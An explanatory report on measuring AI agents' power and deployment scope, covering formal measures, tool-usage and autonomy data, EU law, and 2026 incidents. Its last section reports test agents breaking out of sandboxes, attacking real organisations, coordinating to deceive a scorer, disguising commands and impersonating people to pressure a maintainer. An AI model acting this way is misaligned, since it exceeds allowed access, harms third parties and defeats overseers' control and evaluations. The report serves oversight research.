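The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for being in state *s*, because the agent cannot control where it already is. *V*\*(*s*) is the highest total reward the agent can expect from *s* onwards. The discount rate *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much each step counts relative to the one before, and the fraction in front keeps the result on the same scale as a single reward.

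Suppose the reward for each state is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. An agent that has been shut down can only stay shut down, so its POWER is the average reward of one state, 1/2. An agent that can move to either of two states and remain there will choose the better one, whose reward averages 2/3. With *n* such states, POWER is *n*/(*n* + 1).

*V*\* assumes perfect play, so a beginner and a grandmaster in the same chess position have the same POWER. Empowerment in its original form also assumes the best possible distribution over actions. Both measures therefore tend to overstate what a weak agent would achieve. An inability argument needs an upper bound, so overestimating is safer than underestimating.

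POWER depends on the chosen distribution of goals. If the only goal in the distribution is to be shut down, the shutdown state has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues reply that, in their example, the state with more options has at least as much POWER as the others under most distributions. An assessor still has to pick one distribution to calculate POWER, and has no obvious way to choose it when the system's goals are unknown.

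### Measures of impact

Other researchers have used similar ideas to score actions instead of positions. Developers can subtract such a score from an agent's reward so that the agent avoids changes it doesn't need to make. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines the agent's total reward as *r* − *βd*, where *r* is the reward for the task, *d* is the distance between the current state and a baseline, and *β* sets how much that distance matters. With a suitable *β*, an agent will walk around a vase but will still break eggs to make an omelette.

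If *d* measures how hard it would be to get back to the baseline, any irreversible action receives the maximum penalty, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is no greater than for breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues instead propose *relative reachability*, which is the reduction in how easily the agent can reach each state, averaged over all possible states.

For example, three vases that may each be whole or broken have eight possible arrangements. If all three are whole, the agent can reach all eight. Breaking one vase puts half of the arrangements permanently out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5, and breaking all three leaves only one, for a penalty of 0.875. The penalty grows more slowly than the damage. With a hundred vases, the penalty for breaking them all is almost exactly 1, only about twice the 0.5 for breaking one.

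*Attainable utility preservation*, which Turner and others proposed, replaces the list of states with a set of auxiliary goals and measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve them. If keeping each of the hundred vases whole is a separate goal, the penalty for breaking them all is a hundred times the penalty for breaking one. As with POWER, the result depends on which goals the designers choose.

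*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) points out that attainable utility preservation penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Relative reachability, in its standard form, penalises only losses. For example, an agent that copies an administrator's password puts no state out of reach, so relative reachability does not penalise it. Attainable utility preservation does, because the password makes many goals easier to achieve. It is therefore the more relevant measure when the worry is that an agent will take resources.

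The choice of baseline also affects how the agent behaves. Krakovna and colleagues describe a sushi restaurant where a customer is about to eat a dish from a conveyor belt. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to take the dish away, because nobody can restore it once the customer has eaten it. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a belt may collect the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have been smashed without the agent. They favour comparing each action with doing nothing for that step, and including the effects that follow later.

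With this baseline, both measures avoided the bad behaviour in Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, all in tiny grid worlds. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* extends attainable utility preservation by adjusting the penalty's strength during use, which gives a guarantee about the long-run rate of bad outcomes. This guarantee is less useful against harms that would be unacceptable even once.

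### Optimisation power

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power*, a 2008 essay, scores a result by how unlikely anything as good would have been by chance. One ranks all possible outcomes by the agent's preferences, finds the share that are at least as good as the actual outcome, and takes the logarithm:

optimisation power = −log<sub>2</sub>(share of outcomes at least as good)

An outcome in the best thousandth of possibilities scores about 10 bits, and one in the best millionth about 20.

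A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, an essay that reviews such definitions, objects that the score doesn't account for how hard an outcome is to achieve. If one button produces the agent's ideal world and another produces a taco, pressing the first scores far more bits, although both are equally easy to press. This is a defect when judging skill but closer to an advantage when judging danger, because an agent that finds a password in a shared folder can open the same accounts as one that worked hard to get it.

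Chance also needs a definition. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* uses a default distribution, such as what one would expect if the agent did nothing, and the score can change a great deal depending on which default is chosen. For example, finding a taco is more remarkable in a desert than in Berkeley.

Because the measure uses only a ranking, it also leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. The second best of three outcomes scores the same whether it is nearly as good as the best or nearly as bad as the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to include these differences, but in one attempt, adding a terrible outcome that never happens can make the score arbitrarily low. The essay ends without a satisfactory definition.

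### Stakes and missing models

None of the measures in bits reflects what is at stake. The table compares a switch that can cut off a hospital's power with a display that can show any of 1,024 colours. It assumes that every setting is equally likely by default, that goals are random as in the earlier example, and that the agent gets the setting it most prefers.

| What the agent controls | Empowerment | Optimisation power | POWER |
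|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0.5 |
| Hospital power switch | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.667 |
| Display with 1,024 colours | 10 bits | 10 bits | 0.999 |

All three measures rank the display above the switch. Yudkowsky's own essay includes a switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed, and setting it correctly counts as only 1 bit. An assessor could exclude the display by choosing a sensor that registers only the power supply, but then a hospital's supply and a corridor light's would each count as 1 bit.

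POWER can reflect stakes if the assessor builds them into the distribution of goals. If rewards for the hospital's two states ranged from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, the switch would score about 67. But the assessor would first have to decide how much the hospital matters, and the formula would add little to that judgement.

Each of these measures also requires a model of the environment, meaning a list of possible states and the probability that each action leads to each of them. A company that connects an AI agent to its e-mail and customer records has no such model. Yudkowsky accepts that optimisation power cannot be calculated exactly for most real problems, and offers the idea as a standard to compare cruder methods against.

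EELMA replaces the model with records of past runs (800 for the Tower of Hanoi). But a permission the agent never used in those runs adds nothing to its score, even if it would let the agent empty a bank account. Song and colleagues add that empowerment misses indirect influence over what other people or agents believe and decide. An agent that persuades an administrator to make a change for it may therefore have more reach than its score reflects.

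## Measuring deployment scope in practice

A company that can't calculate its agent's empowerment can still write down the access it has given the agent. Such a record includes permissions the agent has never used, which an estimate from past runs leaves out. Deployment scope has at least six dimensions:

- *Tools and permissions*: what the agent can read, change, send or run, and on whose account.
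- *Budget*: the money and computing power it can use before somebody has to approve more.
- *Running time without review*: how long it works before a person looks at what it has done.
- *Reversibility*: which of its actions people can undo, how quickly and at what cost.
- *Users*: how many people give it instructions or receive its output.
- *Copies*: how many instances run at once.

Limits that look modest separately can multiply. If each copy of an agent may spend $100 a day, a hundred copies can spend $10,000 a day. If the accounts are checked once a week, they can spend $70,000 before anyone notices.

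*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a proposal for governing agents, recommends sorting them by the actions they can carry out on their own, such as running code or modifying documents, rather than by their particular tools. It calls these actions "capabilities", but this report treats them as part of scope. The advice is sensible because two tools with different names may both run any code the agent writes. Permissions also matter, since an e-mail tool that can only save drafts leaves the sending to a person.

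How long an AI system runs before a person reviews its work depends largely on the role that designers give the user. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels of autonomy by that role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a company can supervise a very capable model closely or let a weak one run unattended.

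### What a system can do now and what it could get to

A list of permissions describes a system's present setting. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2023) explains why that may not be enough. It calls the resources and opportunities a system has for influencing the world, such as an internet connection, its *available affordances*, and distinguishes three sets of abilities.

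- *Absolute capabilities* are everything the system could do given any affordances at all. A trained chatbot that sits in storage, with nobody running it, still has the absolute capability to chat.
- *Contextual capabilities* are what it can do right now with the affordances it has. A system without an internet connection isn't contextually capable of browsing the web, however good it would be at it.
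- *Reachable capabilities* include the contextual ones, plus whatever the system could do with further affordances that it can obtain from where it is. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a model that can't add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web and find a calculator.

Giving a system more access enlarges its contextual and reachable capabilities but leaves its absolute capabilities unchanged. The claim that a system is safe because its access is too narrow therefore has to be about its reachable capabilities. A company that checks only what its agent can do today has examined the agent's contextual capabilities but not its reachable ones.

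Reachable capabilities are much harder to list than present permissions. An assessor would have to follow every chain of steps that starts from those permissions, and some chains use access that nobody meant to grant. The assessor also needs to know how skilled the system is, because a password file extends a system's reach only if the system can find and use it.

Sharkey and colleagues count a system's distribution, meaning how many people it interacts with and how far others have built it into their own systems, as one of its affordances. Releasing a model to the public therefore suddenly increases what it can do, even if its weights haven't changed. They recommend releasing systems in stages and auditing every proposal to widen a system's affordances. They also warn that danger can begin before release, because a system connected to the internet during training may already have dangerous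 access.

### Reading scope from an agent's code

The harness controls much of an agent's scope, so an inspector can learn a good deal about that scope by reading the harness's code. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring this code on two attributes, impact and oversight. The paper demonstrates the method on AutoGen, a framework for building agents, and on selected applications. The method doesn't require running the agent, so it is cheaper than testing the agent and avoids the risk of damage during a test.

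Suppose two companies use the same model. One company's harness requires a person to confirm each command, and the other's runs whatever the model writes. A test of the model alone would give both companies the same result, but an inspector who reads the code can see the difference. The inspector would also find a payment function that the agent has never called.

But the code alone doesn't show how much access an agent has or how closely people watch it. A line that lets an agent run commands doesn't show which databases the agent's account can open, and an administrator can widen that account's access without changing the harness. A confirmation step in the code may also provide little oversight in practice, because someone who approves 300 requests a day probably isn't reading them all. To measure access and oversight, researchers need data on how agents are used.

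### What tools agents have

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examines the tools that developers publish for agents. Most large developers of agents support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to other software. An *MCP server* is a small program that gives an agent access to something such as a calendar, a database or a web browser. An *MCP tool* is one of the functions the server offers, such as adding an appointment.

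Stein collected 177,436 tools on 19,388 servers from two public sources, GitHub and the Smithery registry. The tools date from November 2024 to February 2026. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sorted them into three types. *Perception tools* read or retrieve data, such as by searching for concert tickets. *Reasoning tools* help an agent plan, calculate or analyse. *Action tools* change something outside the agent, such as by editing a file, sending an e-mail or steering a drone. To check the model's classifications, fourteen people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning each sorted 100 tools, and their classifications matched the model's 81 per cent of the time.

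Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27 to 65 per cent over the 16 months, and from 21 to 71 per cent among tools from registered companies. Tools that let an agent control a browser or a whole computer accounted for much of the increase.

General-purpose tools are the hardest to describe in a record of scope. A tool that only transfers cryptocurrency has an obvious purpose, but an agent with a browser can do almost anything a person can do on a website, including paying for things. General-purpose tools rose from 41 to 50 per cent of downloads, and 94 per cent of downloads of general-purpose servers involved tools for action. As these tools spread, an operator who records only the names of an agent's tools will know less about what the agent can do. The operator would also have to record which websites the agent may visit and which accounts it is logged in to.

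Most action tools support work of moderate consequence, such as administering computer systems. Even in high-stakes occupations, the published tools tend to handle the less critical parts. For example, medical tools process images but don't authorise prescriptions. Finance is an exception, with more action tools than the overall pattern would predict. The number of servers that can make payments grew roughly in line with the total number of tools. It rose 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, while the total number of tools rose about 36-fold over roughly the same period.

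### What downloads leave out

Stein estimates use from downloads, but the two can differ widely. Somebody may install a server whose tools their agent never calls. A company that sets up a new virtual machine for every job may download the same server a thousand times, while a company that installs it once and uses it all year is counted once.

Many tools don't appear in the download figures because companies build private tools for their own systems, run servers remotely, or install from saved copies. Adding a ready-made connector to a chatbot doesn't generate a download either. Stein could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers to download records. He warns that the figures may mostly show what developers are trying out rather than what companies use in routine work. Software and IT tools made up 90 per cent of downloads but 80 per cent of actual uses counted on Smithery, so the download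 figures somewhat overrepresent developers' use.

The method of counting may also raise the action share. Stein had download figures for servers but not for individual tools, so he counted each installation as one use of every tool on the server. Suppose a browser server has 20 action tools, such as clicking and typing, and a search server has one perception tool. One installation of the first and ten of the second would count as 20 uses of action tools and 10 of perception tools. Action would make up two-thirds of the total even though ten of the eleven installations were for searching. The shift towards action is large enough that it is probably real, but the 65 per cent figure does not measure the share of agents' steps that change something.

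### How long people let agents work

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gets closer to actual behaviour, because the company could observe its own model, Claude, in use. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its programming agent. Its public API, which customers use to connect their own software to Claude, let it examine many kinds of agents, but only one tool call at a time.

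Anthropic measured the length of each turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts working to when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, and that figure hardly changed. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in the three months to early January 2026. It has fallen somewhat since mid-January, perhaps because the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday to more narrowly defined work.

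The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that greater capability was not the only cause, and that existing models could already have worked independently for longer than users let them. If that is right, scope can grow quickly without any new model, because people come to trust the one they have. About 20 per cent of newer users' sessions ran with every action approved automatically, compared with more than 40 per cent for users who had completed 750 sessions.

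Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in when needed. It acknowledges that experienced users may instead be setting harder tasks that need more correction. On the API, a person appeared to be involved in 87 per cent of tool calls for the simplest tasks and 67 per cent for complex ones, so human involvement was lower where there was more room for error.

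Turn length is a rough measure of autonomy. A faster model finishes the same work in less time, so its turns are shorter even if the user gives it the same freedom. Turn length also isn't directly comparable to METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task would take a person.

### What a million tool calls showed

Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its API and had Claude classify each one from its context. About 80 per cent appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in 73 per cent, and 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, such as sending an e-mail to a customer.

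These figures are reassuring about typical use, but they depend on Claude's judgement of limited evidence. When Anthropic's staff checked a sample by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none, so 73 per cent is an upper bound on the involvement Claude could see. Actual involvement could be higher, because a customer's staff may review an agent's work later in a system that Anthropic can't observe. Anthropic also couldn't always tell real actions from simulated ones, and it believes that many of the apparent data thefts in the sample were security tests.

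The sample covers one company's models over a few months, and nearly half of it is software engineering. An agent that makes thousands of small edits also appears far more often than one that makes a single large payment, so irreversible actions may look rarer than they would in a sample of whole deployments.

A small chance of an irreversible action per call can become a large chance per task, because a task can involve many calls. If each call had an independent 0.8 per cent chance of being irreversible, an agent that made 200 calls during a task would have about an 80 per cent chance of making at least one irreversible call. The risk varies among real agents, many of which never send or delete anything.

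### Small rates at large scale

Even a small percentage of irreversible actions can amount to a large number. If 0.8 per cent of agents' actions are irreversible, 100 million actions would include 800,000 irreversible ones. Checking each for one minute would take one person more than 13,000 hours, or about seven years of full-time work.

A person wasn't necessarily involved in those 800,000 irreversible calls. No person appeared to be involved in 27 per cent of all calls, or 27 million out of 100 million. Those 27 million may include none of the irreversible calls if people concentrate on irreversible steps, but could include all 800,000 if people don't. The overlap can't be worked out from the two percentages alone.

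Most irreversible actions are harmless. A correct e-mail, for example, can't be unsent but does no damage. But if one in a thousand irreversible actions is a serious mistake, 800,000 of them will include 800 serious mistakes. Improving the model may not reduce that number. If developers halve the rate of mistakes while use grows tenfold, there will be 4,000. People who judge an agent by its failure rate can therefore reach the opposite conclusion from those affected by its failures, even with the same data.

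The number of copies also affects how errors are distributed. Suppose 10,000 copies of an agent each have a 1 per cent chance of making a certain mistake on a given day. If the mistakes are independent, the daily total will usually be close to 100, and a company can plan for that. But copies of one model share the same weights, so they may share the same flaw. If something like a faulty update has a 1 per cent chance each day of making every copy fail, the average is still 100 failures a day, but all 10,000 happen together on about one day in 100. Stein raises this concern about agents in finance and critical infrastructure, where a single bad update to a widely used model could cause failures in many places at once.

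Copies of the same model tend to make similar errors, so a low failure rate per copy is a poor guide to how many could fail on the worst day. Using different models would make the errors less alike, although models trained on similar data may still share some.

### How EU law measures reach

The European Union's AI Act uses some of these dimensions as legal criteria. It places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under *Article 51* (AI Act Service Desk), a model is in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the European Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact, taking into account the criteria in Annex XIII. The law presumes high-impact capabilities if training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations.

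Several of those criteria concern scope. AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* mentions the number of business users and end users, the model's autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can access. The Service Desk's guidance on agents adds that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. A model could therefore fall into the class because of what it can act on, even if the computing power used to train it was below the threshold.

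Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU's internal market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union. The number of registered end users also counts, but the annex sets no threshold for it. Reaching 10,000 business users doesn't automatically put a model in the systemic-risk class, because the Commission still has to weigh the criteria together.

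In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) worked out how regulators could measure a model's reach. They wrote as outside experts for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, and their report doesn't represent the Commission's position. They define reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model, which includes someone who types a question into a chatbot but not someone who reads an AI-written article. This is much narrower than effective reach, which covers everything a system can affect.

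Röttger and colleagues propose that providers report each month how many users sent more than a set number of requests to each model. Counting users is fairly easy on a website with registration. It is harder for an API, where a single registered customer may run a service with a million users of its own. They would therefore have the companies that run such services report their user numbers too, and they accept that some people will be counted twice. They reject public download counts as too remote from actual use, and surveys because people often don't know which version of a model they are using.

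Röttger and colleagues are mainly concerned about bias. A chatbot that slightly misrepresents a political question has little effect on one person but may shift public opinion if millions use it. This can happen with quite ordinary models, so limited capability doesn't prevent it. They don't think reach alone could plausibly cause a catastrophe, but they think its risks are almost certainly present already.

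The number of users is a good measure of scope for this kind of harm, but not for agents. An engineer who runs a hundred agents counts as one user, and a model that controls part of an electricity grid might have only a handful of users. Röttger and colleagues recognise that use in critical settings could also pose a systemic risk, but they leave it outside their definition. The Act's criteria on autonomy and tools could cover such cases, but they include no number comparable to 10,000.

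### What counts as one system

Recording the number of copies requires knowing where one system ends and another begins. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a story set in 2030. A user accepts a Claude agent's offer to speed up a slow home internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult a GPT-based service and work with a group of small Qwen agents and the Alexa system that runs the user's home. Three months later, the FBI tells the user that the home network has been using nearby networks, including a defence contractor's. By then the Qwen agents no longer exist, and nobody can establish which system decided to use those networks.

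The original Claude agent and its copies could count as one system, because they started out identical, or as eighteen, because each had its own task and memory. Hardware doesn't settle which count is right, since a single conversation may move between processors in different places. Counting agents is already a problem for Anthropic, which runs the model but can't count its customers' agents because it has no reliable way to link separate API requests into sessions.

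Arbel and colleagues distinguish *thin identity*, which connects each action to a person who can answer for it, from *thick identity*, which separates the AI agents themselves into lasting units, each with a coherent set of goals. Thin identity is enough to send someone a bill or withdraw a permission. They argue that thick identity is necessary for the law to deter agents directly, because a penalty on the wrong system deters nobody. How the law divides agents into units also affects how much risk they will take, because copies with a shared goal have less to lose if only the one that gets caught is shut down.

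Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI agents run. It could hold property and be sued, and every action on its behalf would need a digital certificate. They expect the agents in charge of an A-corp's money and computing power to share control only with agents that have the same goals, so each A-corp would behave as a single unit. Courts could then count A-corps instead of copies. The certificates would help with thin identity whatever goals the agents have. The prediction about shared goals depends on agents valuing resources enough to guard them, and Thorstad and Tarsney give reasons to doubt that simply having goals would lead agents to do so.

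What to count when measuring deployment scope depends on the harm being considered. To assess the volume of work, an operator should count running instances, and the story has eighteen Claude agents. To assess the risk of a shared flaw, the operator should count sets of weights, and all eighteen agents use the same one. To limit spending, the operator should count the accounts that agents can draw on, because eighteen agents sharing one payment card can spend no more than one agent with that card.

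### Three deployments compared

The comparison below, which uses invented figures, shows why these dimensions don't combine into one score. The chatbot answers questions from the public and has no tools. The coding agent works inside one firm, partly overnight. The purchasing agent orders supplies under a daily spending cap, and staff check its orders every hour.

| | Chatbot | Coding agent | Purchasing agent |
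|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and permissions | None | Edits files and runs code on the firm's machines | Orders and pays for supplies |
| Spending limit per day | $0 | $0 | $5,000 |
| Longest run without review | 30 seconds | 8 hours | 1 hour |
| Irreversible actions per day | 0 | 5 | 40 |
| Users | 5 million | 200 | 5 |
| Copies at once | 20,000 | 100 | 1 |

The chatbot has the most users and copies, the coding agent runs longest without review, and the purchasing agent has the most money and takes the most irreversible actions. Suppose an assessor gives three points for the highest figure in each of the five numerical rows, two for the next and one for the lowest, splitting points for ties. The coding agent then scores 10.5 points, the purchasing agent 10 and the chatbot 9.5.

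If the assessor gives users and copies double weight, the chatbot ranks first with 15.5 points. If spending and irreversible actions get double weight, the purchasing agent ranks first with 16. Each deployment can rank first, depending on weights the assessor has to choose. Using the raw figures instead of points would not help, because the assessor would then need an exchange rate between users, dollars and hours.

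A single kind of harm is easier to assess. If the bank enforces the purchasing agent's cap and the agent can't get past the bank's controls, the agent's payments can't cost the firm more than $5,000 a day. This is the strongest form of the claim about narrow access, because it doesn't depend on an estimate of the agent's skill. But the cap limits only payments, so if the agent can also sign contracts, it may commit the firm to far more.

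The table does not record where an agent's output goes. The coding agent's figures are modest, but if the firm sells the software the agent works on, a flaw could reach every customer. The chatbot takes no irreversible actions itself, but its users may take some on its advice. If one user in 100,000 follows a seriously harmful answer in a year, that is 50 people.

An assessor can still compare two versions of the same deployment without choosing weights, as long as one is at least as wide as the other on every dimension. For example, raising the purchasing agent's cap to $50,000 and changing nothing else widens its scope. Sharkey and colleagues' proposal to audit every expansion of a system's affordances requires only such comparisons, which makes it more practical than ranking all deployments on one scale.

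## When systems reach further than they were allowed

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents under test at Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI got into systems, or approached people, that no record of their deployment scope would have mentioned. Effective reach can exceed scope in at least four ways:

- *Configuration errors*: a machine that its operators believe is sealed off has an internet connection.
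- *Leftover credentials*: somebody has left a working password or access key where an agent can find it.
- *Open network routes*: a service that the agent may use is connected to others that it may not.
- *Other people's insecure systems*: once an agent is on the internet, its reach depends on how well strangers have protected their own computers.

### A connection nobody knew about

Irregular, one of the outside firms Anthropic pays to run some of its tests of hacking skill, held capture-the-flag exercises in which Claude models had to break into made-up companies. The instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the models broke into three real organisations.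 This happened in six of the 141,006 test runs the company reviewed.

Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. When the model had trouble reaching the fictional target, it attacked the real company, took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. In the last run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

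Anthropic considers these incidents more an operational failure than a failure of the models' goals. That is reasonable where a model believed its false instructions, but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which recognised in all four runs that the target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 noted that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. Only the research model, the newest of the three, stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic sees a possible improvement from older to newer models but warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

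The models could get online without bypassing any barrier. Even before the tests began, it was untrue that their access was too narrow for them to do harm, and neither company knew this.

### A refusal that did not hold

In June 2026, OpenAI gave an agent an ordinary research question about public spending on medicines in Australia. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into an old statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It read non-public statistics and parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server.

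OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor". But nobody had asked the agent to attack anything. Its operators had given it access to public websites, and the portal's weak security let it reach files that were not public.

Marles had described the agents' use of three other Australian sites as entirely normal. By a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had taken data, some of it non-public, from at least five federal and state government sites. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

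### From a sealed test to another company's servers

The most serious incident began in a test environment that OpenAI believed was secure. In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Each agent worked in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment, with no direct internet access and no permission to contact the other agents. However, the agents could install software from a shared internal server.

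That server could itself fetch material from outside. From 8 July, agents exploited flaws in it to reach the internet, according to OpenAI's technical report. One agent then found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset. Between 11 and 13 July, agents used exposed credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run commands on 41 of its production machines, gain administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and download four private code repositories.

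OpenAI had received warnings for two months. In May, agents whose tasks depended on missing files began leaving notes for one another on the shared server. By 26 May some agents had used the server to reach the internet, and an internal team saw signs of this. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run could continue. On 5 July they found that agents had gained administrator access to the server, so they took it offline and rebuilt it without the login all the agents had shared. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

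Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of the signs could have triggered an earlier response. In the July repair, staff removed the routes they knew about but the agents found another, which shows how hard it is to limit a system's reach this way.

### What many agents reached together

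OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the shared server. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. These 700 were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched.

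Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could complete. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that those tasks made up 93 per cent of those discussed on the message board. Within hours, the agents worked out how to generate the secret strings that counted as proof of success. They did not simply submit them, because they believed the automated scorer would read their records and reject an answer obtained by the wrong method. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not implemented that check.

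The agents therefore looked for ways to deceive the scorer. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI says they were looking for solutions. In both accounts, the agents sought access to help them finish a test.

One agent became a coordinator and sent about 10 per cent of all assignments while it was active. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments so that others could learn from the results. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents achieved things together that none could have done alone.

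A simple calculation shows how sharing can have this effect. Suppose a break-in requires three separate discoveries, and each agent has a 1 per cent chance of making each one. A lone agent has a one-in-a-million chance of making all three. If 1,200 agents work without contact, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is only about 0.12 per cent. If they share their discoveries, only one agent needs to make each discovery, and the group is almost certain to succeed. Real copies of a model tend to overlook the same things, so the advantage would be smaller. But a red team that tests one agent at a time could still greatly underestimate what a group can do when its members communicate.

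It is less clear how much the Hugging Face breach itself depended on the number of agents. OpenAI attributes the main sequence of break-ins to one instance of an internal research model that it had trained to be highly persistent, so fewer than 700 agents might have been enough. But sharing among agents meant that later ones needed less skill. For instance, one agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol used a credential from the message board to read protected data.

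An agent's discoveries can also remain useful after it stops running. On 19 July, agents based on a different internal model came across keys and code that earlier agents had left on OpenAI's server, and used them to regain administrator access. An operator who wants to limit a group's reach therefore has to consider what its members can leave for one another, as well as how many run at once.

The investigation has limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope and could redact non-public information. They had about 1,300 records of individual runs, more than they could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. About 7 per cent of the records they assessed contained commands that an agent had disguised, though only on a small scale. The researchers did not examine OpenAI's response or check the claims in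 its technical report.

### Access granted for one purpose and used for another

Unlike the two companies, AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, so that they could download tools. In July 2026 it ran a hacking exercise on simulated networks 122 times with seven models. It switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full ability. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs, or 8 per cent.

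The worst of these actions was one agent's attempt to get harmful code accepted into an open-source project. The agent invented several people and used these false identities to put pressure on a maintainer. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it says that several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

None of these agents broke out of its sandbox. A record of their scope could accurately have listed "internet access", but that access covered much more than AISI had in mind, because the internet connects an agent to people as well as to software. Nobody had told the agents what they must not do there, according to a passage of AISI's technical report quoted in Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Clearer instructions might have prevented some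 of the behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could solve the task only by going beyond its limits. AISI doubts that this is the whole explanation, since agents sometimes acted this way even with correct instructions.

The 8 per cent figure is uncertain even for this exercise. If the runs had been independent, 10 out of 122 would be consistent with a true rate of about 4.5 to 14 per cent. But they were not fully independent, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, which left messages and accounts that later agents found and used. The rate also varied by model. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35. The other five models took none in 44 runs.

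### How long discovery took

The sooner an operator discovers that an agent has exceeded its scope, the less the agent can do with the extra reach. For each case, the table gives the time from the first known breach or unsanctioned act to when the developer or tester identified what had happened.

| Incident | First breach or act | Identified | Delay | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
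| Anthropic's evaluations | April | 24 July | 3 to 4 months | Review of past test runs |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August | 54 days | Review of past runs |
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days | Alert on OpenAI's systems, then contact with Hugging Face |
| AISI's exercise | 25 July | 28 July | 3 days | Alert about data leaving a test system |

Even nine days is slow for this kind of incident, because the agents at Hugging Face needed less than 13 hours to get from a single machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but this was a known attack, and a new one might look different. AISI's experience is better evidence for monitoring, because its staff stopped all the runs within an hour of a real alert.

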